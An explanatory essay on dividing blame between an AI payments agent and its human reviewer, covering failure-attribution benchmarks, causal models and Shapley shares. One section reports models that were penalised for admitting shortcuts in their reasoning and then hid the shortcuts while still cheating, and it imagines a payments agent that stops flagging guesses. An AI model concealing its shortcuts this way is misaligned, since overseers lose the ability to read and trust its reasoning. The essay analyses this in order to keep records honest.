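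Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the payments agent probably falls outside these duties. But the list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers. If the company bought an AI system to score the reviewer from the approval logs, that system could be high-risk even if the agent is not. The Act leaves most of the contents of the logs open, setting minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must identify the people who verified each result. A company that wants to attribute responsibility between people and agents would need a similar record for every approval.

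A log also has to identify the agent, which is harder when several copies are running or when agents from different companies deal with each other. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as each aircraft has its own registration. Anyone dealing with the instance could look up information about it. After an incident, an investigator would know whom to contact, but would still have to work out what went wrong. Tobin South and colleagues proposed in 2025 that agents carry credentials stating who delegated authority to them and with what limits. In the payments case, a credential could show that the head of payments had authorised the agent to prepare payments up to a certain amount.

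### Naming the agent and the step

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that people needed 20 to 24 minutes on average to label one failed run. At that speed, labeling the 100 wrong payments would take roughly 37 hours a month. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the work, and they call this automated failure attribution. An automated method takes a transcript of a failed run, in which one agent acts at each step, and outputs the agent responsible and the decisive step.

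Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the task and released Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 systems of language-model agents. Human experts labelled each run with the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The researchers score a method in two ways:

- Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which it names the right agent.
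- Step accuracy is the share of runs in which it names exactly the right step.

An agent usually acts several times in a run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. In the tests reported in "Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?", the highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

Later methods do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier methods confuse the original error with its symptoms. Its method, EMFA, starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces back through the steps that supplied its information. It marks where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected, and separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves. This produces at most four candidate steps. A language model then judges which correction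 would have made the run succeed, without rerunning it.

The table below compares EMFA with simpler methods and with newer models given ordinary prompts. The results for the simpler methods come from Liao and colleagues, and those for the newer models come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The short runs average about 9 steps and the long ones about 29.

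| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| One prompt with the whole transcript | 59.5% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 5.2% |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |

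With an ordinary prompt, the newer models did about as well as EMFA did with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so much of the improvement may come from better models. The comparison is rough, though. The percentages in the last two rows suggest that Zheng and colleagues tested only 28 of the long runs. If so, one more correct answer would add 3.6 points.

Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models fail to identify the failing step because they lack the information or because they don't use it. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise that step. With the best prompt, Qwen 7B, a small open model, found the right step in 14.3% of the short runs, while the probe found it in 47.6%. The researchers then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the step and the parts that write the answer,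 which raised the model's own accuracy to 30.2%. They conclude that models contain more information about the failure than their answers show.

The probe was trained on labelled failures and the prompted model was not, so some of the gap may come from that training rather than from hidden knowledge. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using no labelled failures. It compares the probability a model assigns to each step before and after reinforcement learning, and comes close to the step accuracy of a method trained for the task.

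### High scores without diagnosis

Labelling failures by hand takes a lot of work, so some researchers create failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. To make each one, researchers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. They therefore know which step they changed, but the insertion can leave traces.

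Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in 311 runs of an agent that plays a text game, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error. Picking the last step with any reasoning identified the failed step in 99.7% of runs, without using the content of the reasoning. Small models trained on the labels for these runs scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points more than GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while models without that training lost at most 9.

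A related problem appeared in a benchmark that mixes inserted errors with natural ones. A probe found 77.8% of the inserted errors but only 30.9% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A company should therefore test a diagnostic tool on its own real failures before choosing it. The payments company, for example, could run the tool on 50 wrong payments that its staff have already investigated and compare the tool's answers with theirs.

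### One right step or several

People also find the task hard. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had graduate students in computer science label failed runs that averaged 156 steps. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements. The best automated method matched the final label in 24.1% of the 1,140 runs.

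How often annotators agree depends on the kind of work. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement of 0.91 for customer-service runs of about 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs of about 120 steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Preparing a payment is short and follows fixed rules, so people should agree about it more often than about a long programming task.

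When experts disagree about which step caused a failure, they usually discuss it until they agree on one label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that this discards useful information, because a failure can have several defensible explanations. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was right to start by writing code, so they blame different steps. For the paper's benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%.

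MP-Bench therefore ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, rather than naming a single correct one. A method scores well if it puts the steps with the most votes first, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long runs and 0.79 on the short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random ranking. The researchers conclude that language models are better at failure attribution than the earlier benchmarks suggested.

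That conclusion seems only partly right. The ranking score gives partial credit, so it will look better than exact accuracy even if the models are no better at diagnosis. The experts could also mark as many steps as they liked, so some of their disagreement may be about how many minor faults to list, not about the main cause. But a ranked list is probably more useful to a company than a single answer, because the company can fix more than one thing.

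### Testing a diagnosis by replay

Another way to settle disagreements is to change the suspected step and see whether the run succeeds. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark on this idea, using a simulated back office in which agents issue refunds, cancel orders and update stock. The test has four stages:

1. An AI diagnoser reads a failed run, then chooses one step and one replacement action.
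2. The researchers restore the simulation to its exact state before that step.
3. They carry out the replacement action and let the original agent continue, five times.
4. They do the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo, and subtract its success rate.

The placebo matters because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help. If four of five runs succeed with the new action and one of five succeeds with the old one, the diagnosis scores 80 − 20 = 60 points.

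Canale and Soulis tested how well 13 models could diagnose 62 failures. The best, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For five of the failures, no model found the right diagnosis. Canale and Soulis also had five models watch runs as they happened, with one chance to intervene. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but the worst of the five at live supervision.

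Restarting from the middle of a run is better than repeating the whole task because later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change (*Beyond Skill Evolution*, 2026). *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a variant in which the same model redoes one step several times and the researcher measures how much the outcomes shift. The payments company could use either method on a copy of its supplier database, so that no money moves.

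A successful replay shows that a change would have worked, but it does not necessarily identify the original cause, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. In the payments case, correcting the agent's draft would have prevented each wrong payment, and so would correcting it at the approval stage, so both diagnoses would pass the test.

### The missing human

None of these benchmarks includes the steps of a real human reviewer. The closest is Barke and colleagues' study of 39 failed runs in which a language model played a retail customer. In a third of them, the critical failure was that the agent lacked information about what the customer wanted. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) surveys real people about how serious five types of agent failure are and how easy they would be to notice, but it doesn't label the steps of a run.

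A researcher who added human reviewers would have to choose how to assign responsibility. For Who&When, Zhang and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the failure, which for all 100 wrong payments is the agent's draft. Chen and colleagues look instead for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later party had the job of catching the error and missed it, they attribute the failure to that party, so they would trace all 100 wrong payments to the reviewer's approval.

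An automated method could therefore be perfectly accurate under either definition, but the company would get opposite answers from the same transcripts. Whoever chooses the definition has in effect decided whether to hold the agent or the reviewer responsible before looking at any payments. The method could not identify the manager under either definition, because the decision about the caseload is not a step in the transcript.

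Missed checks are also hard to label because the reviewer's fault is an omission. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) labels AI agents' failures by replaying runs and looking for the database change that caused each failure. If an agent failed because it never made a necessary change, there is no wrong action to find, so the label goes on the point where the agent gave up. The equivalent for the reviewer is the click on "approve", which looks the same in the log whether the reviewer spent two minutes on the invoice or never opened it.

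### When penalties corrupt the records

All of this assumes that the records are honest, and they may stop being honest once a party is penalised for what they contain. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was mostly solved. Google gave the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) had reported a similar result. A model that was penalised for writing about its plans to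 cheat on coding tasks learned to hide the plans and kept cheating.

The same could happen in the payments case if the provider trained the agent on the company's records. Suppose the agent writes "account number unclear, using last month's" beside some drafts, and the provider penalizes these notes in training. The agent may stop writing the notes but keep guessing, and the reviewer would lose the best available sign of which drafts to check.

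The company can limit the damage by keeping the agent's reasoning and the reviewer's notes separate from records that neither of them writes. These include the database's record of each change, the bank's confirmation and the supplier's complaint. If penalties are based on these outside records, the agent and the reviewer have less reason to hide things in their own. An agent under pressure to reduce complaints might still learn to leave out a note that would help an investigator.

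Reviewers can respond in the same way. A reviewer who writes "no time to open the invoice" gives the auditor evidence about the caseload. If the company cuts the reviewer's bonus for every such note, the reviewer will probably stop writing them. If it penalises the reviewer for approving invoices unopened, the reviewer can open each one and close it again, and the log will show all 10,000 as opened.

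## Asking what would have happened otherwise

Even accurate records show only what happened. To decide whether the agent's error or the reviewer's haste made a difference, the company needs a counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened if one of them had acted differently. The company can test some counterfactuals about the agent by replaying its run, but it has to base counterfactuals about the reviewer on a model of how the work gets done, because it can't replay a person's review.

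### The but-for test

The simplest test is whether the outcome would have happened without the party's act. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) traces the idea back at least to David Hume in 1748 and describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury lawsuits.

Correcting the draft at either stage would have prevented each of the 100 wrong payments, so the agent and the reviewer both pass the test as full causes of all of them. This leaves the company with no way to divide the harm between the two.

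The test has a different problem when either of two acts would have been enough. Suppose the company hires a second reviewer so that payments don't have to wait when one is away, and lets either reviewer, Asha or Ben, release a payment alone. The agent drafts a payment to a supplier's old account, and both approve it. If either had refused, the other's approval would still have released the money. Neither approval passes the test, so only the agent's error counts as a cause. Under this test, a company could clear a careless reviewer by hiring another who carelessly approves the same payments.

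### Structural causal models

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl repaired the test using structural causal models. Such a model consists of variables and equations that say how some variables depend on others. A model for Asha and Ben could have four variables:

- *D* is 1 if the draft is wrong and 0 if it is right.
- *A* is 1 if Asha approves the draft and 0 if she refuses.
- *B* is 1 if Ben approves the draft and 0 if he refuses.
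- *W* is 1 if a wrong payment goes out and 0 if not.

The equation for the outcome is:

*W* = *D* × max(*A*, *B*)

Background conditions, such as how legible the scan is and how tired Asha is, set the values of *D*, *A* and *B*. To find out what would have happened if Asha had refused, the analyst sets *A* to 0, leaves everything else alone and solves the equations again. *W* is still 1 because Ben approved.

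Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, an act caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a contingency, meaning some setting of the other variables, under which the outcome depends on the act. The contingency must not change the outcome by itself while the act stays the same, even if the steps between the act and the outcome keep their actual values.
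3. The cause contains nothing unnecessary. Approving the draft can be a cause, but approving the draft and sneezing cannot.

For Asha, the contingency is that Ben refuses. The wrong payment then goes out if she approves but not if she refuses, so her approval is a cause. Ben's approval is a cause for the same reason.

The rule about actual values deals with cases in which one act takes effect before the other can. Suppose Asha approves the draft at 10:00, the bank sends the money at once, and Ben clicks "approve" at 10:05. Ben's click released nothing, so it would be odd to call it a cause. The equation above can't express this because it treats the two approvals alike. If the analyst adds variables for whose approval released the money, the model counts Asha's approval as a cause but not Ben's. Halpern uses an example of two children throwing rocks at a bottle to show that, in general, the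 model needs a variable whose value depends on which act was the actual cause. In this case, the analyst could get that value from a timestamp.

An act that the model leaves out can't be a cause in that model. Without a variable for the caseload, for example, the manager can't be a cause. Halpern considers it an advantage that the definition depends on the model, because people who disagree about a cause can then argue about which model describes the situation better. But, as with automated failure attribution, whoever sets up the analysis has a lot of influence over who gets the blame.

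Including too many variables also causes trouble. The reviewer's miss is an omission, and the definition allows omissions to be causes. Suppose 99 other employees could have opened the payment system and stopped the payment. If the model includes them, each of their omissions is a cause too. Halpern describes a refinement, developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, that ranks situations by how normal they are. An alternative situation counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. Reviewers normally check the payments assigned to them, and other staff normally leave those payments alone, so only the reviewer's omission is a cause.

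Normality can mean what usually happens, what morality requires or what people have agreed, so the company could use its agreed catch rate of 80% as a norm. Halpern concedes that an analyst can make any causal claim false by choosing a suitable ranking. Anyone who relies on a ranking therefore has to defend it separately.

### Degrees of responsibility

Under all of these definitions an act is either a cause or not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility:

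degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the party's act decisive. A party that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

| Situation | Other changes needed (*k*) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| A sole reviewer approves a wrong draft | 0 | 1 |
| Asha and Ben both approve a wrong draft | 1 | 1/2 each |
| A candidate wins a vote 6–5 | 0 | 1 for each of the six supporters |
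| A candidate wins a vote 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 for each of the eleven supporters |

In the 11–0 vote, one voter's switch would change the winner only if five others had already switched, making the result 6–5.

These degrees don't have to add up to 1, so they are not shares of the outcome, and a company couldn't use them to split a bill. The agent's error has a degree of 1 whether there is one reviewer or two, and the degrees for a wrong payment add up to 2 in both cases. In the 11–0 vote they add up to 11/6.

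Degrees of responsibility are more useful for finding weak points. Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to measure fault tolerance, since a component with a degree of 1 can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the company now requires both Asha and Ben to approve each payment. If both notice the old account number and refuse, each refusal has a degree of 1/2, and the company would still have been safe if one of them had missed it. If only Ben notices, his refusal has a degree of 1, and the company would have made the wrong payment if he had missed it too. An auditor could calculate these degrees for errors that the reviewers stopped, without waiting for a loss.

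The degree is a less convincing measure of how badly someone behaved, because it depends on what other people did. If ten reviewers can each release a payment and all ten approve a wrong one, each has a degree of 1/10, although a sole reviewer who did the same thing would have a degree of 1.

The degree also depends on which contingencies the analyst allows. If Asha approves at 10:00 and Ben at 10:05, Asha's degree is 1 when the analyst may imagine her refusing and Ben's approval still releasing nothing. It is 1/2 when the analyst rules out that scenario as unrealistic.

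Some evidence suggests that Chockler and Halpern's formula matches how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. The formula predicted participants' judgments better than either a simple counterfactual test or a model based on how far each player's answer was from the right one. However, the formula has no term for whether a party is human, so it can't explain why participants in the study by Nyilasy and colleagues assigned more responsibility to a person whose teammate was an AI.

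### Blame and what the party knew

The degree of responsibility depends on all the facts, including those nobody knew at the time, but Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility that a party should have expected before acting. To calculate it, the analyst lists the situations the party considered possible, multiplies the probability of each situation by the party's degree of responsibility in it, and adds the results.

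Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. None of them knows who has it. All ten shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thought it equally likely that any of them had the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

In the payments case, suppose a sole reviewer approves a draft without opening the invoice, knowing that 2% of drafts are wrong. The reviewer's degree of responsibility is 1 if the draft is wrong and 0 if it is correct, so the degree of blame is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02. If the agent had written "account number unclear" beside the draft, and the reviewer knew that 30% of such drafts were wrong, the degree of blame would be 0.30.

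This measure reduces the effect of luck. Two reviewers who skip equally risky invoices get the same blame, even if one of them happens to skip only correct drafts. It also gives the company a reason to keep the agent's notes about its uncertainty, since those notes affect what the reviewer could be expected to know.

The analyst still has to decide whether to judge people by what they believed or by what they should have found out. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing about a dangerous side effect that is well documented in the medical literature. The doctor's blame is 0 based on what the doctor believed, but high based on what the doctor should have found out. A manager who doubled the caseload without asking about the catch rate is in a similar position.

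Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the party, which seem necessary for moral judgments. A reviewer who skipped an invoice because they had only 58 seconds per payment gets the same degree of responsibility as one who skipped it out of boredom.

### When better care only improves the odds

In the examples so far, the model determines what would have happened if someone had acted differently. With a real reviewer, more care only raises the chance of catching an error. The payments reviewer catches 50% of errors, and the agreed standard is 80%. When a wrong payment goes out, how likely is it that a reviewer who met that standard would have caught that particular error?

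The reviewer caught 100 of the agent's 200 errors and missed the other 100. A reviewer working to the standard would have caught 160 and missed 40. How many of the actual reviewer's 100 missed errors would have been caught by working to the standard depends on how many of those 40 are among them. The answer is 80% only if 20 of the 40 are errors that the actual reviewer also missed.

| Assumption | Of the 40, how many the actual reviewer missed | Of the 40, how many the actual reviewer caught | Misses that standard care would have caught |
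|---|---|---|---|
| Better care catches everything that worse care catches | 40 | 0 | 60 of 100 |
| The two results are independent | 20 | 20 | 80 of 100 |
| Standard care misses only errors that the actual reviewer caught | 0 | 40 | 100 of 100 |

The same calculation works with probabilities. Let *C* mean that the actual reviewer catches the error and *S* mean that standard care would catch it:

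P(*S* | not *C*) = [P(*S*) − P(*S* and *C*)] / P(not *C*) = [0.8 − P(*S* and *C*)] / 0.5

P(*S* and *C*) can't be more than 0.5 because the actual reviewer catches half of the errors. It can't be less than 0.5 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.3 because the two groups of caught errors have to overlap by at least that much. The answer is therefore between 60% and 100%, and the catch rates alone can't narrow it further.

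The monthly total doesn't have this problem, because standard care leaves 40 wrong payments instead of 100 on every row of the table. If the results are independent, for example, standard care prevents 80 of the 100 wrong payments but lets through 20 others that the actual reviewer caught. The company can therefore know that the shortfall adds 60 wrong payments a month, which is enough to decide whether to reduce the caseload. But it can't tell from the total whether the reviewer's lapse made the difference to a particular supplier's payment.

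The lowest figure, 60%, assumes that a careful reviewer never misses anything that a hurried one would catch. This is plausible if care just means spending more time on the same checks. But a hurried reviewer might concentrate on the largest payments and catch an error in one of them that a reviewer who spread their attention more evenly would miss. Full independence also seems unlikely, because some errors are easier for everyone to see. If the two reviewers usually find the same errors easy to see, the true figure is between 60% and 80%.

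Better records can narrow the range. Suppose half of the agent's 200 errors are wrong amounts and the other half are old account numbers. The reviewer catches 90 of the wrong amounts but only 10 of the old account numbers. The company knows from the months before the caseload doubled that standard care catches all 100 wrong amounts and 60 of the old account numbers. The overall catch rates are still 50% for the reviewer and 80% for standard care. But standard care would have caught all 10 of the missed amounts and between 50 and 60 of the 90 missed account numbers, so the share of missed errors it would have caught is now between 60% and 70%.

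The range is even wider for the agent, which errs on 2% of payments when it should err on 1%. Given one of its errors, the chance that an agent meeting the standard would have got that payment right is between 50% and 100%. If the two agents' errors were independent, it would be 99%. If the provider has a version that errs on only 1% of payments, though, the company can check by running it on the 200 invoices that the current agent got wrong and counting how many it gets right.

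### Why more logs don't settle the question

Computer scientists who calculate counterfactuals usually add an assumption that picks one figure from the range. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) uses one called noise monotonicity. In its models, a hidden random number stands for luck at each step. The assumption is that a higher number can push the result in only one direction along a chosen ordering, whatever the circumstances. In the payments case, with "missed" ranked below "caught", standard care would then catch every error the actual reviewer catches, which gives an answer of 60%.

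In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) instead assume that luck is independent across different circumstances. They reuse the real result if an imagined sequence of events matches the real one, and otherwise draw a new result at random. Applied to the reviewer, this method gives 80%.

Each group points out that its assumption is compatible with any observable set of probabilities for what people do and what happens next. Two analysts could therefore study the same logs and report 60% and 80%, and no number of additional logs would show which of them was right. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that experiments wouldn't solve this either. An experiment can measure the catch rate at each level of care, but it can't have the same person review the same error for the first time both carefully and carelessly.

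The assumption matters more in some cases than in others. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested theirs in a simple simulation of six agents moving through a network, where they knew the true causal model, and found that choosing the wrong ordering sometimes made the estimates much less accurate. In a medical simulation, five other randomly chosen sets of orderings gave similar overall patterns. A company that doesn't know the true model could repeat its calculation under several assumptions and see whether the answer changes.

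The analyst also has to choose a baseline, something to compare the party's conduct with. Li and colleagues want to train AI agents by crediting each action for its effect on the result and not for luck. They list three possible baselines: random actions, a fixed reference policy, and the agent's own usual behaviour. They use the last, which makes sense when the aim is improvement. It would be a poor baseline for judging the payments reviewer, because someone who always catches half of the errors would on average be no worse than usual, and the comparison would hide the shortfall from 80%.

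### Causal models of people working with AI

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, apply counterfactuals to the decision to use AI in the first place. They measure the blameworthiness of an action *a* by comparing it with a reference action *a*′:

δ(*a*, *a*′) = max{0, P(bad outcome | *a*) − P(bad outcome | *a*′)}

In the example of withholding drafts at random, the reviewer got 3% of payments wrong alone and 1% with the agent. Compared with using no agent, the decision to use it has a blameworthiness of max{0, 0.01 − 0.03} = 0. If both parties met their agreed standards, they would get only 0.2% of payments wrong. Compared with that, the present arrangement has a blameworthiness of 0.01 − 0.002 = 0.008. Qi and colleagues also allow savings in time or money to reduce blameworthiness.

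They call an individual error avoidable if the human would have got the case right without the AI, and inevitable otherwise. They tried this on a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, in which the AI makes the diagnosis when its confidence is high and otherwise refers the case to a doctor.

| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the rule for referring cases |
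| Inevitable, not referred to the doctor | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the rule for referring cases |
| Inevitable, referred to the doctor | 2 | The doctor |

Qi and colleagues used a stronger AI model in place of a doctor, so they could run it on the cases that the weaker model had handled alone. A hospital would have to ask doctors to diagnose such cases again, without knowing the AI's answer.

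Responsibility is most debatable for the 83 inevitable errors that the AI did not refer. Referring them would have changed nothing, so the failure to refer them doesn't pass the but-for test. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the designer responsible, arguing that an AI should always consider whether asking for help might reduce the risk. That standard is sensible for an overconfident system, but it is a judgment about how AI should behave, not a finding about what caused the errors.

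When people and AI take turns making decisions, changing one decision can also change the later ones. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of an AI that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, and a clinician who can override each recommendation. The patient dies after the AI recommends one treatment. A different recommendation might have saved the patient because it was medically better, or only because it would have prompted the clinician to override it.

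Their agent-specific effect isolates the part of the change that passes through a chosen party. To find the part that passes through the clinician, they keep the AI's actual recommendations, have the clinician do what the clinician would have done after the different recommendation, and compare the result with what really happened. In their simulations, they examined changes that would have raised the chance of avoiding the death by at least 80 percentage points. Even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly strongly, close to 40% of such changes to the AI's recommendations had an effect of more than 75 points through the clinician. When the clinician never overrode the AI, that effect was zero.

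The same thing could happen with payments. Suppose the agent can't read an account number and guesses. If it had left the field blank, the reviewer would have looked the number up and the payment would have been right. The blank field helps only because the reviewer responds to it, so telling the agent to leave doubtful fields blank will help only if the reviewer has time to fill them in.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) divide the effect of one decision into parts in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. In one simulated case, the clinician followed the AI's advice to use mechanical ventilation, and the treatment eventually failed. Had the clinician overridden the AI and given drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. They attribute 54.4% of this effect to changes in the patient's condition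 and 45.6% to what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards. They then split the 45.6% between the clinician and the AI using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint total.

They suggest that the clinician might reasonably have foreseen the effect on the patient but not how the AI would respond, especially if its software was new. The clinician would then get 73.5% of the blame for the decision instead of all of it. The other 26.5% reflects what the clinician couldn't have predicted. The calculation doesn't assess whether the AI or its provider did anything wrong, so it doesn't show that either deserves that share of the blame.

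In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) consider how much each party could have prevented. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow, one heading west and the other north. If neither brakes, they crash. If only the westbound car brakes, the chance of a crash is 20%, and if only the northbound car brakes, it is 60%. If both brake, it is still 12%.

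When neither car brakes, 100 − 12 = 88 percentage points of the risk were avoidable. Mu and Najib also use the Shapley value to divide these 88 points, assigning 64 to the westbound car and 24 to the northbound car. The westbound car gets more because it was more likely to be able to stop. By the same logic, a skilled reviewer who doesn't check is more responsible than an unskilled one who doesn't. This seems fair for a single accident, but it could discourage parties from becoming more capable.

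These methods require different information, and the payments company has only some of it:

| Method | What the analyst must know | What the payments company has |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable and inevitable errors | What the human alone would have decided in each case | An error rate for the reviewer alone, but no answer for payments where the reviewer saw a draft |
| Agent-specific effects and their decomposition | How each party responds in every situation, how those responses change the situation, and how luck carries over to the imagined case | Estimates of the usual responses from its logs, but no way to test the assumption about luck |
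| Responsibility in probabilistic systems | Every action open to each party, the probability of each result, and the strategy each party followed | Error rates and catch rates under present conditions, but only a guess at the best the reviewer could do |

Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions like theirs often fail in practice. They suggest that analysts could calculate upper and lower bounds instead of a single figure, although the parts might then not add up exactly to the total effect. For one wrong payment, the company would report a 60% to 100% probability that standard care would have caught the error. That is more honest than reporting 80%, but the company still wouldn't know how much of the loss to attribute to the reviewer.

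## Dividing an outcome with the Shapley value

The company can't be certain how better care would have affected a particular payment, but it can calculate monthly totals for different error rates and catch rates. It then needs a rule for dividing a total between the agent and the reviewer. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way of dividing what a group of players earns together. Researchers have since applied it to voting power, shared costs and legal damages. The studies of the sepsis patient and the two cars in the snow also used it.

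### The formula and its axioms

Game theorists call any group of the parties a coalition. The analyst starts by giving every coalition *S* a value, *v*(*S*). In the payments case, this is the number of wrong payments that the members of *S* would have prevented by meeting some standard while everyone else behaved as they actually did. The analyst then imagines the parties joining one at a time, notes how much each adds to the value on joining, and averages the results over every possible order. For party *i* in a group of *n*, the formula is:

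*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every coalition *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of parties in *S*. The last bracket is the marginal contribution of *i*, which is what *i* adds by joining *S*. The fraction before it is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*.

The Shapley value has four properties that game theorists treat as axioms of fairness:

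- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two parties that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: a party that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: an analyst can divide two totals separately, such as wrong payments to domestic and to foreign suppliers, and add up each party's shares. The result is the same as dividing the combined total.

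Efficiency matters because effects measured one party at a time often don't add up to the parties' combined effect. In the 2024 sepsis simulations by Triantafyllou and colleagues, the effect through the clinician plus the effect through the AI differed from their combined effect by up to 95%, while the Shapley shares always summed to the combined effect.

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four axioms. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, consider additivity harder to defend than efficiency or the null-player axiom, because the results being added may depend on each other. However, dropping additivity may not be enough to avoid the Shapley value. The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that it is also the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the condition that a party's share depends only on its marginal contributions and never falls when they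 rise. Doron-Arad and Mossel add that the four axioms can give the parties bad incentives, because credit depends only on how the parties actually produced a result, even if they could have produced it in other ways.

### The payments case

Suppose the company takes perfect work as its baseline. An agent that made no errors would have prevented all 100 wrong payments, and so would a reviewer who caught every error. Whichever party joins first therefore adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 50, the average of its contributions over the two orders.

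The split is equal no matter how careless the reviewer was. If the reviewer had caught 90% of the agent's errors, 20 wrong payments would have gone out and each party's share would have been 10. If the reviewer had caught none, each share would have been 100. The agent's work is the same in both cases, but its share is ten times as large in the second.

Using the agreed standards, a 1% error rate for the agent and an 80% catch rate for the reviewer, gives a different result. Meeting only the agent's standard would have prevented 50 wrong payments, meeting only the reviewer's would have prevented 60, and meeting both would have prevented 80.

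| Order | Agent adds | Reviewer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent joins first | 50 | 80 − 50 = 30 |
| Reviewer joins first | 80 − 60 = 20 | 60 |
| Average | 35 | 45 |

The remaining 20 wrong payments are attributed to neither party because they would have gone out even if both had met their standards. Mu and Najib also leave unavoidable harm unassigned, such as the 12% chance of a crash that remains when both cars brake in the snow. But they measure harm against the best the parties could have done together, while the company measures it against what it agreed to accept. The deployer may therefore have to explain why it accepted 20 wrong payments a month.

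The company could also set a strict standard for one party and a lenient one for the other:

| Standard for the agent | Standard for the reviewer | Agent's share | Reviewer's share | Assigned to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | Catch everything | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| No errors | Catch 80% | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Err on 1% | Catch everything | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| Err on 1% | Catch 80% | 35 | 45 | 20 |
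| Err on 1% | Catch 50% | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The last row might apply if the company decided that 50% was all it could expect of anyone with 58 seconds per payment.

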